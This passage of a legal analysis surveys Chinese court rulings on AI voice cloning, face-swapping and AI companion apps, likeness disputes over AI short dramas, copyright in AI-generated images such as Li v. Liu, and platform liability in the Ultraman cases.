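The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court found that the company could have obtained Wang's voice, since she had published her work on open platforms, and that the two voices were very similar. Because the company controlled the training data, it had to show that the data's source was lawful, and it lost because it could not. Placing this burden on the company matters to claimants, who can rarely see what went into a model. The Chengdu court, by contrast, had not made the defendant disclose its training data. A developer could still win under the Shanghai approach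 if it had good licensing records.

The court also said that ordinary members of the public could connect the synthetic voice with Wang. This is hard to reconcile with its finding on damages that she had little public following. The court seems to have found the company liable because the voices were similar and the company had the opportunity to copy hers. Her small following then reduced the award. Wang had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 50,000.

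The court said judges setting compensation should look first at what the claimant would charge for a similar licence. If they cannot establish that fee, they should weigh factors such as how long the use lasted, how widely the audio spread and how much the voice contributed to the business. Wang's voice had appeared only in short prompts during a brief promotion.

### Blends and soundalikes

Yin's clone came from a single speaker, but a developer can also mix several voices, combining one person's timbre with another's intonation. Under the Beijing test, the mixture would infringe if listeners could still identify one of the speakers, but neither Yin nor Shi settles how a court would decide that. The Chengdu court never established what the Meng Shuai voice was made from.

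A Shanghai court did deal with an admitted mixture of training recordings in 2026, though under different law. A voice-changing app let users speak in the voices of 63 characters from the game *Genshin Impact*. According to Han and Yang's *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？* (2026), the app's operator admitted training its model on the game's audio and other recordings. The operator argued that the law protects only the recognisable voice of a particular person.

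The Pudong New Area court rejected that defence because the game company was suing over unfair competition. Players associated the voices with the game, and the app also used the game's characters and original dialogue to attract customers, who could easily think the service was licensed. The court awarded the company 750,000 yuan, three times Yin's award, for unfair competition and for infringing copyright in the game's images and animation. The actors had transferred the economic rights in their performances by contract.

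The judge, Xu Hongtao, said developers could still imitate general ways of speaking and basic vocal qualities. If a company hired a consenting actor who happens to sound like Yin, people might mistake the result for her, but nobody would have used her recordings. The Shanghai ruling for Wang defines infringement as training on a person's voice without consent to produce a voice that identifies them, wording that also appears in the SPC's 2026 opinions. Under that definition, Yin would probably lose a case against the company, even if the soundalike took jobs from her.

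## He v. an AI companion app, and the face-swapping cases

A Shanghai company's mobile accounting app let users create an "AI companion" to chat with, giving it a name, a profile picture and a relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many users chose a well-known public figure surnamed He and uploaded many photographs of him. Mr. He sued the company in the Beijing Internet Court and won. The SPC named the judgment a typical case in April 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

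The company did more than store the uploads, according to the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*. A clustering algorithm grouped the companions by identity, and a recommendation algorithm offered the "He" character to other users. Users could "train" the character by uploading lines of dialogue, photographs and animated images that suited his persona. Some users reviewed these uploads, and the software screened and sorted them into a library. During a chat, the app chose material from the library to suit the topic and the character's personality. It sent users flirtatious lines and stickers made from the claimant's photographs, according to the Beijing court's 2025 collection.

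### Why the company was not a neutral host

The company said its users had done everything, including choosing the name, uploading the pictures and writing the lines. Its user agreement prohibited infringement, and the company had deleted the companion after a complaint.

That defence often works for a company that only hosts other people's material. In an earlier copyright dispute over a 13-second video commemorating an earthquake, the same court cleared a video app that had deleted the clip after receiving a valid notice.

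The court treated the companion app differently because of its design. The company's rules and algorithms encouraged users to produce the infringing material and organised what they produced, and the company used that material to deliver a core function of the app. The court therefore classed the company as a content provider that had created the character together with its users, and deleting the character after a complaint did not excuse it. The judges added that a developer can get a celebrity's permission more easily than an ordinary user can.

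The court also reasoned more broadly that a company cannot claim "technology neutrality" once it has embedded its own values and purposes in its algorithms. Taken literally, that would cover nearly every platform, since any system for ranking videos serves its owner's purposes. The facts of the case are a better guide to how far the ruling extends. An app that invites users to recreate real people and then promotes the results is in much the same position as the accounting app. It is less clear that the ruling would cover a general chatbot that one user asks to imitate a singer, because the operator has neither organised nor recommended the character.

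The court found that the company, which had acted without the claimant's consent, had infringed his rights in his name and likeness and his general personality right. The general personality right protects personal freedom and dignity where no specific right fully covers the harm. The court needed it because the app also simulated a relationship with the claimant. Users could choose what they and the character called each other, and could come to feel that they were dealing with the real man.

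The court ordered a public apology and 203,000 yuan for economic loss, expenses and emotional distress. The company appealed but later withdrew.

### Liao's videos with another face

Liao, a blogger with a large following, appeared in short videos in traditional Chinese dress. The operator of a face-swapping app turned a series of them into templates that let paying members insert a face of their choice. Before offering the templates, the operator had replaced Liao's face with someone else's but kept her make-up, hairstyle, clothes and movements, as well as the lighting and camera cuts. Liao and another model, Wu, sued separately, and the Beijing Internet Court ruled on both cases on 20 June 2024.

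The court rejected the likeness claim because it found that members of the public watching the template would see somebody other than Liao. The judges accepted that a likeness can extend beyond the face to a distinctive part of the body or a highly recognisable movement, but costume, hair and lighting can be separated from any one person. The court also found that the operator had not defaced or forged her image.

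Liao's claim over personal information succeeded. To make the template, the operator had to collect videos showing her face and run them through software that blended features of a new photograph with some of her original features and expressions. The court held that the operator had processed her personal information without her consent.

The operator argued that another company had supplied the face-swapping technology. This did not help, because the operator had decided how to process the information and how much of it to process (Taylor Wessing, 2024). The fact that anyone could watch the videos online did not help either, since the claimants had marked them as not licensed to paid software. Permission for one use did not cover another, as with the photograph taken for Guo Bing's zoo pass.

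The court ordered an apology and compensation. *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024) gives the amount as 3,500 yuan. Neither side appealed in Liao's case.

### Are the two findings consistent?

The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different stages of the work, and a company can misuse someone's data without showing the public a picture of them. The likeness finding was about the finished template, in which nobody could see Liao's face. The personal information finding was about the source video, in which the software had to analyse and remove her face.

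The likeness finding is harder to defend on the wording of the Civil Code. Article 1019 prohibits making or using a person's likeness without consent, as well as publishing it. The operator took videos that showed Liao's face and used them to build a product. The court said the operator had not used her likeness because it had replaced her face, but that reasoning covers only the finished product. If building the product from the original videos counted as use, Liao would have won on both grounds.

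It is also unclear whose recognition should count. In Yin's case, over a cloned voice, the same court accepted recognition by people in a relevant field. Liao's followers might well have recognised her costumes and camera work, but the court considered only recognition by the general public. However, a follower could recognise the source of a video without believing that the person now shown in it is Liao, so the court had good reason to distinguish the two kinds of recognition.

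In *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ruan (2026), a law professor at Renmin University, criticises courts for weighing all the circumstances together when someone has removed the face from an image. Ruan argues that this leaves too much to the judge's discretion and overlooks the several interests that portrait rights protect: dignity, identity and commercial value. Ruan would vary the test according to the interest at stake. Under that approach, Liao might have had a stronger claim based on commercial value than on dignity, since the app made money from her look without degrading her.

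An earlier case shows that the outcome depended heavily on whether the plaintiff's face appeared. A Chongqing company had put Peng's own portrait into its face-swapping app for paying members to use. The Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held in May 2023 that this infringed the right to likeness. According to WIPO, Peng had asked for an apology and more than 50,000 yuan, and received an apology and 3,000 yuan. Although Peng won on likeness, that is slightly less than the sum reported in the Liao and Wu cases.

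### The photographer's claim

The app in Liao's case had profited from the work that went into the videos as well as from the faces in them, but the judgment left claims over that work open. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, told the Global Times that elements such as costume and lighting reflected other people's labour, which the relevant rights holders could seek to protect (*Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information*, 2024).

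A photographer named Chen sued a different company in Shanghai. Chen had filmed 13 short videos of people in historical costume and owned the copyright. The company used AI to change the faces and put the altered videos in a mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger one. Users could watch or download them there, according to CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer, 29 April 2024* (2026).

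The Jiading District court found the new versions substantially similar to the originals because the scenes, movements and other elements were the same. The company infringed Chen's right to control their distribution over the internet by putting the new versions online without permission. It earned money from advertising and memberships, and the court rejected its defences of fair use and technology neutrality. China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025) reports that the court awarded 7,500 yuan, or about 577 yuan a video, and that neither side appealed.

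Copyright therefore covers much of what Liao could not protect through her likeness, but the claim belongs to whoever owns the videos. A blogger who films herself may be able to claim under both copyright and personal information law, while a model who appears in someone else's video has to rely on her personal information, and the photographer can sue without her. As in Guo's case, the awards are too small to give the model or the photographer much financial reason to sue. The company in Jiading was also easier to sue than the operator of an image generator that responds to users' requests, like those in the Ultraman cases, because it had supplied the infringing videos itself.

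### Degrading pictures of a private person

In *Cheng v. Sun*, the defendant was the person who used the AI tool. Cheng and Sun belonged to the same photography group on the messaging app WeChat. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photograph into an anime-style picture of Cheng in revealing clothes, then posted it to the group. Cheng repeatedly told Sun to stop, but Sun kept making pictures and sent them to Cheng privately. These pictures showed exposed breasts and a deformed body, with wooden legs in one and three arms in another.

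The Beijing Internet Court treated the group post and the private messages separately. The post infringed Cheng's likeness rights because the picture matched the original in face shape, pose and styling, and the group could tell from these features and the conversation whom it showed. It also harmed Cheng's reputation by prompting crude discussion in the group. The group did not see the private pictures, so for those the court relied on the general personality right and held that they humiliated Cheng and violated Cheng's dignity. It ordered Sun to apologise publicly and pay for emotional harm. Neither side appealed.

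The court applied a looser test for recognition here than it had to Liao. An anime drawing was enough, and only the members of one chat group had to recognise Cheng. This makes sense when the harm is humiliation in front of acquaintances. It also means that someone who is not famous can have a claim, provided that somebody who saw the picture knew who it was.

### Actors' faces in AI-made dramas

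By 2026 the main source of new disputes was short dramas, series made for phones with episodes a few minutes long. *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) reports that AI had cut the cost of an episode from 50,000 yuan to 5,000. But video models tend to change a character's face between shots. The Beijing Evening News reported in *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般* (2026) that some producers solve this by giving the model photographs of a real person from several angles as a "visual anchor". Others blend the features of several people.

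The Beijing Internet Court issued the leading judgment, which it publicised on 23 March 2026. Legal Daily's *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026) identifies the claimant as the actress Dilraba Dilmurat. She found her face on a character in two segments of a 44-episode drama and sued the producer and a company that had shown the series on its video platform.

The producer called the resemblance a coincidence. It said it had used prompts such as "pretty journalist", had never referred to the actress, and had removed the material when she complained. When the court asked for a demonstration, the producer could not reproduce its process and blamed technical and account problems. The judge, Zhao Qi, held that a face need not match exactly if the public can recognise the person. *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that she relied partly on online comments that had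 named the actress.

The court also held the broadcaster liable. Its licence to distribute the drama did not cover the actress's likeness, and it had not reviewed the content properly. Both companies had to apologise on their video platforms and compensate her.

A defence of coincidence can be plausible. A producer told 市象 (2026), in *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战*, that his team's videos often set off warnings about resemblance to a star, sometimes because of a single frame, even though the team held rights to the faces it used. The Beijing court did not have to decide how to treat a resemblance proven to be accidental, because the producer in its case had no evidence. A producer who had kept its prompts and source images might at least argue that it was not at fault and owed no damages. It would have more trouble justifying leaving the drama online after viewers had named the actress.

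Courts have not ruled on most of the other disputes. Many have gone through Hongguo, a short-drama app owned by ByteDance, which applies its own rules when deciding to remove a series.

| Dispute | In court, as of late November 2026 | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Dilraba Dilmurat | Judgment against the producer and broadcaster | The producer said it removed the material after her complaint |
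| Zhao Liying | Hearing on 10 November, no judgment yet | Hongguo announced new likeness controls in the same month |
| *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, costume blogger | Settlement before trial | Hongguo removed the series and barred its producer from uploading for 15 days |
| *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, model | Case pending | Same sanction |

Both women alleged that *Peach Blossom Hairpin* had turned the blogger into a greedy character and the model into a violent one. Hongguo, the platform, acted because the producer could not adequately show that it had followed the rules on using faces. No court has found that the producer infringed the women's rights.

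The actress Zhao Liying's suit could settle more than the others because she is suing the operator of the Hongguo app, its parent company and an individual. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* that the Mentougou District court in Beijing has the case. Her side says dramas on the app used her features without permission and put her likeness on their covers.

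She could draw on He's case by arguing that Hongguo controls how dramas reach viewers and how they earn money. Hongguo's best answer would be that it receives finished dramas, whereas the accounting app helped users build the character. The facts behind the ruling against the broadcaster in Dilraba's case are closer to hers, but a company that licenses a series can review it more easily than an app that receives thousands. Judge Zhao Qi has said that platforms cannot use the volume of uploads as an excuse.

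Hongguo reported that by October 2026 it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works that it suspected of misusing someone's likeness, and that it had caught 99% of them before anyone complained, according to CCTV Finance's *红果短剧，最新公告！* (2026). It had also received more than 1,500 complaints since April and upheld about 60% of them. The company published these numbers a week after Zhao Liying's hearing. A commentary in Zhejiang Daily, *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026), cautions that the works were only suspected of infringement. Hongguo acknowledged that blended and altered faces had defeated some of its checks. Removing a work may end the exposure quickly, but it does not give the person damages or an apology.

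Blended faces are also a problem in court, especially for people viewers would not recognise. In July 2026, a little-known advertising actress surnamed Feng noticed that the heroine of an AI drama resembled her, down to the angle of a few strands of hair in an old photograph. An employee of the production company had long been one of her WeChat contacts and could have seen the photograph there. The company denied using it and would not show her its prompts. Recognition by online commenters had helped Dilraba, but commenters disagreed about whether Feng and the heroine looked alike.

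Jimu News's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026) reports that after Feng posted videos about the dispute, the company sued her for damaging its reputation. In mid-August, the company replaced the heroine's face. Two weeks later, it still had not shown Feng how it had made the original face.

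## Li v. Liu: copyright in AI-generated pictures

Li Yunkai sued to protect a picture he had made with AI, unlike the claimants in the voice and face cases, who objected to what other people had made of them with AI. In February 2023 he used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to produce a photograph-like portrait of a young woman. He posted it on the social platform Xiaohongshu as "Spring Breeze Brings Tenderness". Four days later a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem. The platform's watermark, which carried Li's user name, was missing from the picture Liu used.

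Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court for an apology and 5,000 yuan. More than 170,000 people watched the hearing online, according to Sixth Tone. The court ruled for Li on 27 November 2023. Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, calls the ruling the first Chinese decision on whether AI-generated images can be copyrighted and who their author is.

### How Li made the picture

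The Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 11279* (2023) describes Li's process step by step. Li first downloaded a version of the model tuned for Asian faces and a small add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress. He then typed in prompts, the words that describe the picture a user wants. His prompts included "ultra photorealistic", "japan idol", "reddish-brown plaits", "golden hour" and "film grain".

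Li also entered a much longer list of negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out, such as cartoons, missing fingers and blurred images. A bilingual version of the judgment shows that he wrote only the first few and copied the rest from an online forum.

He then chose the settings:

- 33 steps, the number of passes in which the model refines the image
- a height of 768 pixels
- a guidance scale of 9, which controls how closely the model follows the prompts
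- a seed of 2692150200, the number that fixes the random noise from which the picture starts

After seeing the first result, Li adjusted the strength of the add-on, lowered the seed by one, and added words including "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera". Liu used the fourth picture.

Li gave the court a video in which he repeated these steps. During the proceedings he also changed individual prompts and settings, and the picture changed each time. The judges inferred that different people using the same model would get different pictures, so the result was not mechanical.

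The demonstration is weaker evidence that Li controlled what the picture looked like. Changing the seed by one also produces a new picture, and nobody can predict how it will look. Checking whether the picture changed in the way his prompts described would have been a better test.

### The court's test

The Copyright Law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art or science that can be expressed in some form. Li's picture looked like an ordinary photograph or painting, so the court quickly accepted that it was art and had a form. Most of the court's reasoning concerns intellectual input, originality and authorship.

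The court counted everything Li did between having the idea and picking the final picture as intellectual input. He designed how the woman would appear, chose and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and selected the result he wanted.

To be original, a work must show personal expression, and its author must have completed it independently. Effort alone is not enough, and a work is not original if anyone following the same formula would get the same result. The judges acknowledged that the model had drawn nearly all the lines and colours, but found that Li had shaped the character through his prompts and the layout through his settings, and that his later changes showed aesthetic judgement. Liu had no evidence that anyone else had made the picture, so the court accepted that Li had.

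The court still had to decide who the author was. Under Article 11 of the Copyright Law, an author must be a person or an organisation, which ruled out the model. The model's developer was not the author either, because it had built a tool for creating pictures but had no part in creating this one. The developer had also disclaimed any rights in the output in its licence. Li had set up the model for his purpose and chosen the picture, so he was the author.

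The judges also considered a client who tells a painter what to paint. The painter is normally the author, because the painter has a will and exercises judgement. A model has no will, so the court saw Li as a person using a tool, much like a photographer with a smartphone. This explains why the model could not be the author, but not why instructions that would not make a client the author of a painting are enough when a model generates the picture.

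The court found that Liu had infringed Li's right to be credited and his right to control the picture's distribution online. It ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan, the statutory minimum when nobody can establish the loss, the profit or a licence fee. Liu submitted a listing offering more than 12,000 AI pictures of women for 9.9 yuan, but the court could not tell whether they were comparable to Li's.

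The judges added that Li should tell the public he had used AI, and accepted his hashtag "AI illustration" as sufficient. Neither side appealed, according to the Beijing court's 2025 collection. Huanqiu reports that Li gave up the 500 yuan in January 2024 because he cared more about the court's standard than the result.

### Earlier cases on text

Chinese courts had already ruled on copyright in machine-written text. In 2019, in the Feilin law firm's suit against Baidu, the Beijing Internet Court held that a report generated by a legal database from search terms could be original but was not a work, because no natural person had created it (*Civil Judgment (2018) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 239*). The user still had some legally protected interests in the report. Feilin won on the text of its article, which the court found the firm had written itself. Later that year a court in Shenzhen protected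 a stock market report produced by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, templates and style.

### One picture protected, two refused

Courts after Li v. Liu looked more closely at how the claimant had made the picture.

| Picture | Court | What the claimant could show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-heart balloon on a river | Changshu, October 2024 | Record of prompt changes; Photoshop editing | Protected, 10,000 yuan |
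| Butterfly-shaped chairs | Zhangjiagang, March 2025 | A short prompt, with no record of later choices | Refused |
| Cat-shaped crystal pendant | Beijing Internet Court, announced September 2025 | A reconstruction made during the lawsuit | Refused, upheld on appeal |

The designer Lin Chen made the balloon picture with Midjourney, an online image generator. The balloon is half a heart, and its reflection in the water completes the shape. Lin changed the prompts dozens of times to adjust details such as the balloon's size and lighting, edited the result in Photoshop, and put it back into the AI tool for further rounds, according to CCTV's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权？* (2025). Two companies used the picture in online promotions, and one of them built a real balloon and displayed it on a lake in Changshu.

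To check Lin's description, the court logged into Midjourney during the hearing and reviewed the user information and the history of prompt changes, according to China IP Law Update's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection*. The court held both companies liable for using the picture but not for the balloon because, as LexBlog explains, Lin's copyright covered the picture and not the idea of a half-heart on water.

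In Zhangjiagang, a designer named Feng used Midjourney to make three pictures of children's chairs with a jelly-like texture. She posted them online with her prompts, hoping to interest manufacturers. One approached her, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her published prompts to generate similar designs, modified them several times and sold the chairs. Feng sued for 200,000 yuan but lost the case.

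*A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that Feng could not generate the same chairs again, even with almost identical prompts, and acknowledged that the tool's output was random. The court wanted records showing that she had made distinctive choices, for example by refining the prompts or adjusting the settings after the first result, but she had none. According to China Law Insight, the court also refused to protect the prompts.

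Technology's Legal Edge says Feng appealed and lost, while Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* says neither side appealed. Feng might not have stopped the factory even if the Zhangjiagang court had found copyright in her pictures. If it had followed the Changshu court's reasoning about the balloon, she would still have had to show that the finished chairs copied her pictures and not just the idea of a butterfly chair.

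The court that had decided in Li's favour also heard the pendant case. Zhou, a content creator, shared the picture in a WeChat group while working with a technology company, which later used it in its promotions. The company said it had helped choose the materials and prompts. Zhou had no records from the original session and tried to recreate the picture during the lawsuit.

China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains why Zhou's reconstruction failed. Zhou had used a software function that generates a description of a finished image, and that description could not show what Zhou had originally typed. Li had also given his court a reconstruction, but he made it with his original prompts and settings, which reproduced the disputed picture.

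Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the pendant ruling, said that the burden of proof is essentially the same for AI pictures and traditional art, but that courts need to look at each case more closely because AI takes much less effort. Wang advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, selections and edits.

### Does the user control the picture?

Judge Zhu Ge, who presided over Li v. Liu, told Huanqiu that courts have to decide case by case. In Zhu's view, differences between the pictures people produce can reflect their creative input. The court also argued on economic grounds that, because copyright exists to encourage creation, it should encourage people to use the newest tools.

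The main objection rests on the rule that copyright protects only expression, not ideas. In a survey of the Chinese debate, *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), law professor Zhang Jinping cites Wang Qian and Li Chen among the scholars who oppose protection. In their view, a prompt is only an idea for a picture, and the model turns it into lines and colours in ways the user can neither foresee nor control.

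Zhang Jinping thinks the Beijing court's comparison with photography also fails here. The classic authority is an 1884 American case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The photographer had arranged Wilde's pose, clothes and lighting, and the camera recorded what was in front of it. A prompt describes a picture in words, and the model determines most of how it looks. The US Copyright Office refused to register a Midjourney picture whose maker said he had entered 624 prompts.

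In November 2025, Shanghai's Huangpu District court held that a claimant's Midjourney prompts lacked the originality needed for copyright because they were unordered lists, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). Li's prompts were mostly lists as well, yet the Beijing court counted choosing and ordering them as part of his creative contribution. The rulings can both be right, because Li claimed copyright in the picture rather than the prompts, and he also relied on his settings, revisions and final selection. But if the prompts contain no protectable expression, his claim depends more on those other choices.

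Zhang Jinping opposed copyright protection for AI-generated pictures in 2023 but now supports it on three conditions. The user must describe the picture's key elements, control the model well enough that those elements appear in the result, and keep a record of the process. Under this test, a single detailed prompt would not be enough, because nobody could tell whether the user or the model determined the result. A court in Wuhan took a similar approach, protecting a picture after finding that the claimant's prompts corresponded to the picture's elements and effects.

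The record requirement is partly meant to prevent abuse, such as generating hundreds of pictures, posting them online and demanding money from anyone who uses one. Zhang Jinping also worries that users might claim copyright in a picture but blame the AI provider if the picture copies someone else's work, an issue in the Ultraman cases.

Jiang Ge, another scholar cited in the survey, argues that honest creators should have no duty to keep such evidence, because it makes licensing and litigation more expensive for them too. A company that wants to use an AI picture without paying could challenge the picture's maker to produce the records.

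### How much the facts explain

According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang courts applied the same test. All three asked whether a person had made an original intellectual contribution, and Feng had the weakest evidence of one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *China Trends and Developments*, that courts used to accept basic human selection and direction but now demand substantive control and rigorous records.

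Differences in the facts explain most of the results. Lin would probably have won in any of these courts, and Zhou would probably have lost. Changshu and Zhangjiagang are both county-level cities under Suzhou, and their courts agreed that AI-assisted pictures can have copyright. The facts also explain the Beijing court's apparent change of mind about proof. Liu had no competing account of who made the portrait, while the company in the pendant case said it had taken part.

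The standard of proof has still become stricter. In 2023 the court was willing to presume that Li had worked independently unless someone proved otherwise. In the pendant case it told creators to explain their thinking, prompts and revisions, and to submit evidence. Creators who kept no records might have benefited from the earlier presumption, but they now have little chance.

The courts also treat randomness differently. The Beijing court found in Li's favor partly because small changes produced different pictures, which suggested room for personal choice, while in Zhangjiagang variation between attempts hurt Feng's case because it suggested that chance had shaped the chairs. Li could repeat his result largely because Stable Diffusion normally returns the same picture when the model, prompts, settings and seed are the same. Repeating it is good evidence of what he did but not of how creative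 he was, since a painter could not reproduce a canvas exactly.

Li's own case now looks borderline. He had complete records, which would satisfy the later courts, but he made only three changes, and only one of them involved words. A court that insisted on substantive control could reasonably reject his claim. No higher court reviewed his victory, and the SPC left copyrightability open in its September 2026 opinions.

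## The Ultraman cases: AI services that generate infringing pictures

In Li v. Liu, the Beijing court treated an image generator as a tool and its user as the author. By the same reasoning, the user would be the infringer if the picture copied someone else's character. Shanghai Character License Administrative (SCLA) holds exclusive rights in China to Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction hero, under license from the character's owner, Tsuburaya Productions. It sued the AI services rather than their users and won two judgments in 2024.

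| | Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | Hangzhou Internet Court, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How users got the picture | They typed "Ultraman" | They used add-on models that other users had trained on Ultraman pictures |
| Liability | Direct: the service itself copied and adapted the character | Contributory: the platform helped its users infringe |
| Award, including expenses | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
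| Ordered | Stronger keyword filtering and similar measures | Removal of the published pictures and add-on models, and preventive measures |
| Refused | Deletion of Ultraman works from the training data | Deletion of everything on the platform related to Ultraman |

### A picture from a typed name

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website, called Tab in accounts of the case, that offered a chatbot and an image generator. The image generator used another company's model through a software interface. In late December 2023, SCLA found that the site generated pictures of Ultraman on request. The court ruled on 8 February 2024, a month and three days after SCLA filed the case, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

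KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the court presumed the defendant had access to Ultraman because the character is famous and Chinese streaming sites carry the series. The prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to one of SCLA's. Asking for long hair produced a new picture that kept much of the original design. The court found that the service had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character.

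Lawyers disagree about the basis for this finding. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, call it strict liability, because the court did not ask whether the company intended the copying or could have prevented it. Cai and Qiu (2026), who compare the main cases in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, think the company's control over the output mattered. KWM's account fits the first reading better, since the court found infringement from access and similarity alone. When deciding damages, the court used the CAC's rules to assess the company's conduct.

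### From a CAC rule to a damages award

The CAC's generative AI rules, in force for about six months by then, helped SCLA get compensation even though they create no right to it:

1. SCLA proved that the service had infringed its rights under the Copyright Law, which gave it a claim.
2. The defendant said the rules did not apply to it because the model belonged to someone else. The court pointed to Article 22(2), which also counts a company as a provider if it offers a service through another program's interface.
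3. The court then compared the defendant's conduct with the duties of a provider and found three failings.
4. It treated those failings as a lack of reasonable care, and therefore as fault.
5. Having found both infringement and fault, it awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan.

The three failings were these:

- **No complaint channel.** Article 15 requires one, and the site still had none by the time of the trial.
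- **No warning about infringement.** The court relied on Article 4(3) and 4(5). The defendant had not told users, in its terms of service or elsewhere, to respect other people's intellectual property. The judges thought users might not understand the risk.
- **No label on the pictures.** Article 12 requires labels, as does Article 17 of the earlier deep synthesis rules. The court said that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public's right to know.

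The CAC's rules specifically require complaint channels and labels. The duty to warn users comes more from the court, which derived it from Article 4's general principles of respecting intellectual property and making services more transparent. A company could put such a warning in its terms of service.

Some of the failings are more closely linked to SCLA's loss than others. A complaint channel might have let SCLA get the character blocked without suing. A label would have done little, because someone who types "Ultraman" into an image generator already knows that a machine drew the result, and a labelled picture would still copy the character. The court seems to have treated the missing label as a sign of general carelessness. A provider that had met all three duties would probably still have had to stop producing the pictures, but would have had a good argument against paying damages.

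Courts have since applied a labelling duty to a user as well. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against someone who had posted AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had depended on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the user had broken existing rules by failing to label the videos or cite sources. The court ordered an apology and compensation. Because the claims were false, the agency had a strong case even without the labelling rule.

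### What the Guangzhou court ordered

The defendant had started to filter some keywords, but during the trial other words associated with Ultraman still produced the character. The court ordered it to stop prompts related to Ultraman from producing substantially similar pictures. That may be difficult with a list of banned words, since a user can describe the character's appearance without naming him.

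SCLA also asked the court to make the defendant delete Ultraman works from the training data. The court refused because the defendant had not trained the model. The company that had trained it was not a party, so no one was held responsible for the training. The judges also warned against overburdening providers while the industry was still young.

### Ultraman as an add-on

The Hangzhou platform let users train LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") models, small add-ons that adjust a large image model so that it reliably draws a particular character or style. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained the add-on. Once the user had published it, other people could combine it with a base model to generate their own Ultraman pictures.

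SCLA sued the operator, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, for 300,000 yuan. It also asked the court to make the platform delete all related models, pictures and data and block the character's name across the site, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The operator replied that users had supplied the training pictures and that it only provided neutral tools. It relied on the safe harbour rule, under which a host owes no damages if it had no earlier reason to know about the infringing material and promptly removes it after a notice.

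The court agreed that the platform had not infringed directly, because users had decided what to generate and whom to show it to, and there was no evidence that the operator had conspired with them. The judges also said that a provider has no general duty to screen everything in advance. But they rejected the safe harbour defence because the operator should have known what was happening.

The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the court's reasons: Ultraman was famous, and the platform displayed infringing material on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models. The court gave particular weight to the Ultraman add-on. An ordinary image model's output is fairly unpredictable, but a model with the add-on could reproduce the character repeatedly, which made infringement easier to foresee.

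The operator had also done little to prevent infringement. Its user agreement said it would not review uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show that it had put a complaint channel in a prominent place. After SCLA sued, the operator blocked some material and began checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that the operator could have acted earlier.

Hogan Lovells mentions no article of the CAC's rules in its account of the two Hangzhou judgments, so the link to regulation is looser than in Guangzhou. But the Hangzhou courts expected much the same precautions. The first court looked for a complaint channel, and the appeal court said platforms should have reasonable terms of use, user guides and effective monitoring. Once judges regard such precautions as ordinary care, a claimant can rely on their absence without proving that the defendant broke a regulation.

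The court ordered the operator to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering those add-ons, and take steps to prevent further infringement. It refused to order the wider deletion because users might lawfully study or enjoy pictures stored in their own accounts, and the rights holder or its licensees might use the platform themselves.

SCLA appealed over unfair competition, objecting to 18 pictures and models that bore some resemblance to Ultraman. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court said that this was a copyright question and that unfair competition law should not give the claimant a second way to make the same complaint. It upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. The Zhejiang High People's Court later named the case one of its typical intellectual property cases of 2024.

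### Can both judgments be right?

The facts partly explain the different results. In Guangzhou, the model could already draw Ultraman when the user typed his name, while in Hangzhou, users had to add the character themselves. A company that supplies the picture is closer to a publisher than one that hosts a user's add-on.

But the courts' reasoning also conflicts. The Hangzhou court stressed that users had issued the commands, which was equally true in Guangzhou, where the court gave that fact no weight. The CAC's rules do not resolve the conflict, since they describe these companies as service providers but also make them responsible as producers of online content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Intellectual Property 2026* that platforms are generally not direct infringers unless they supply infringing training data, control the generation or collude with users. Under that rule,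 the Guangzhou defendant would be a direct infringer only if operating the website counts as control.

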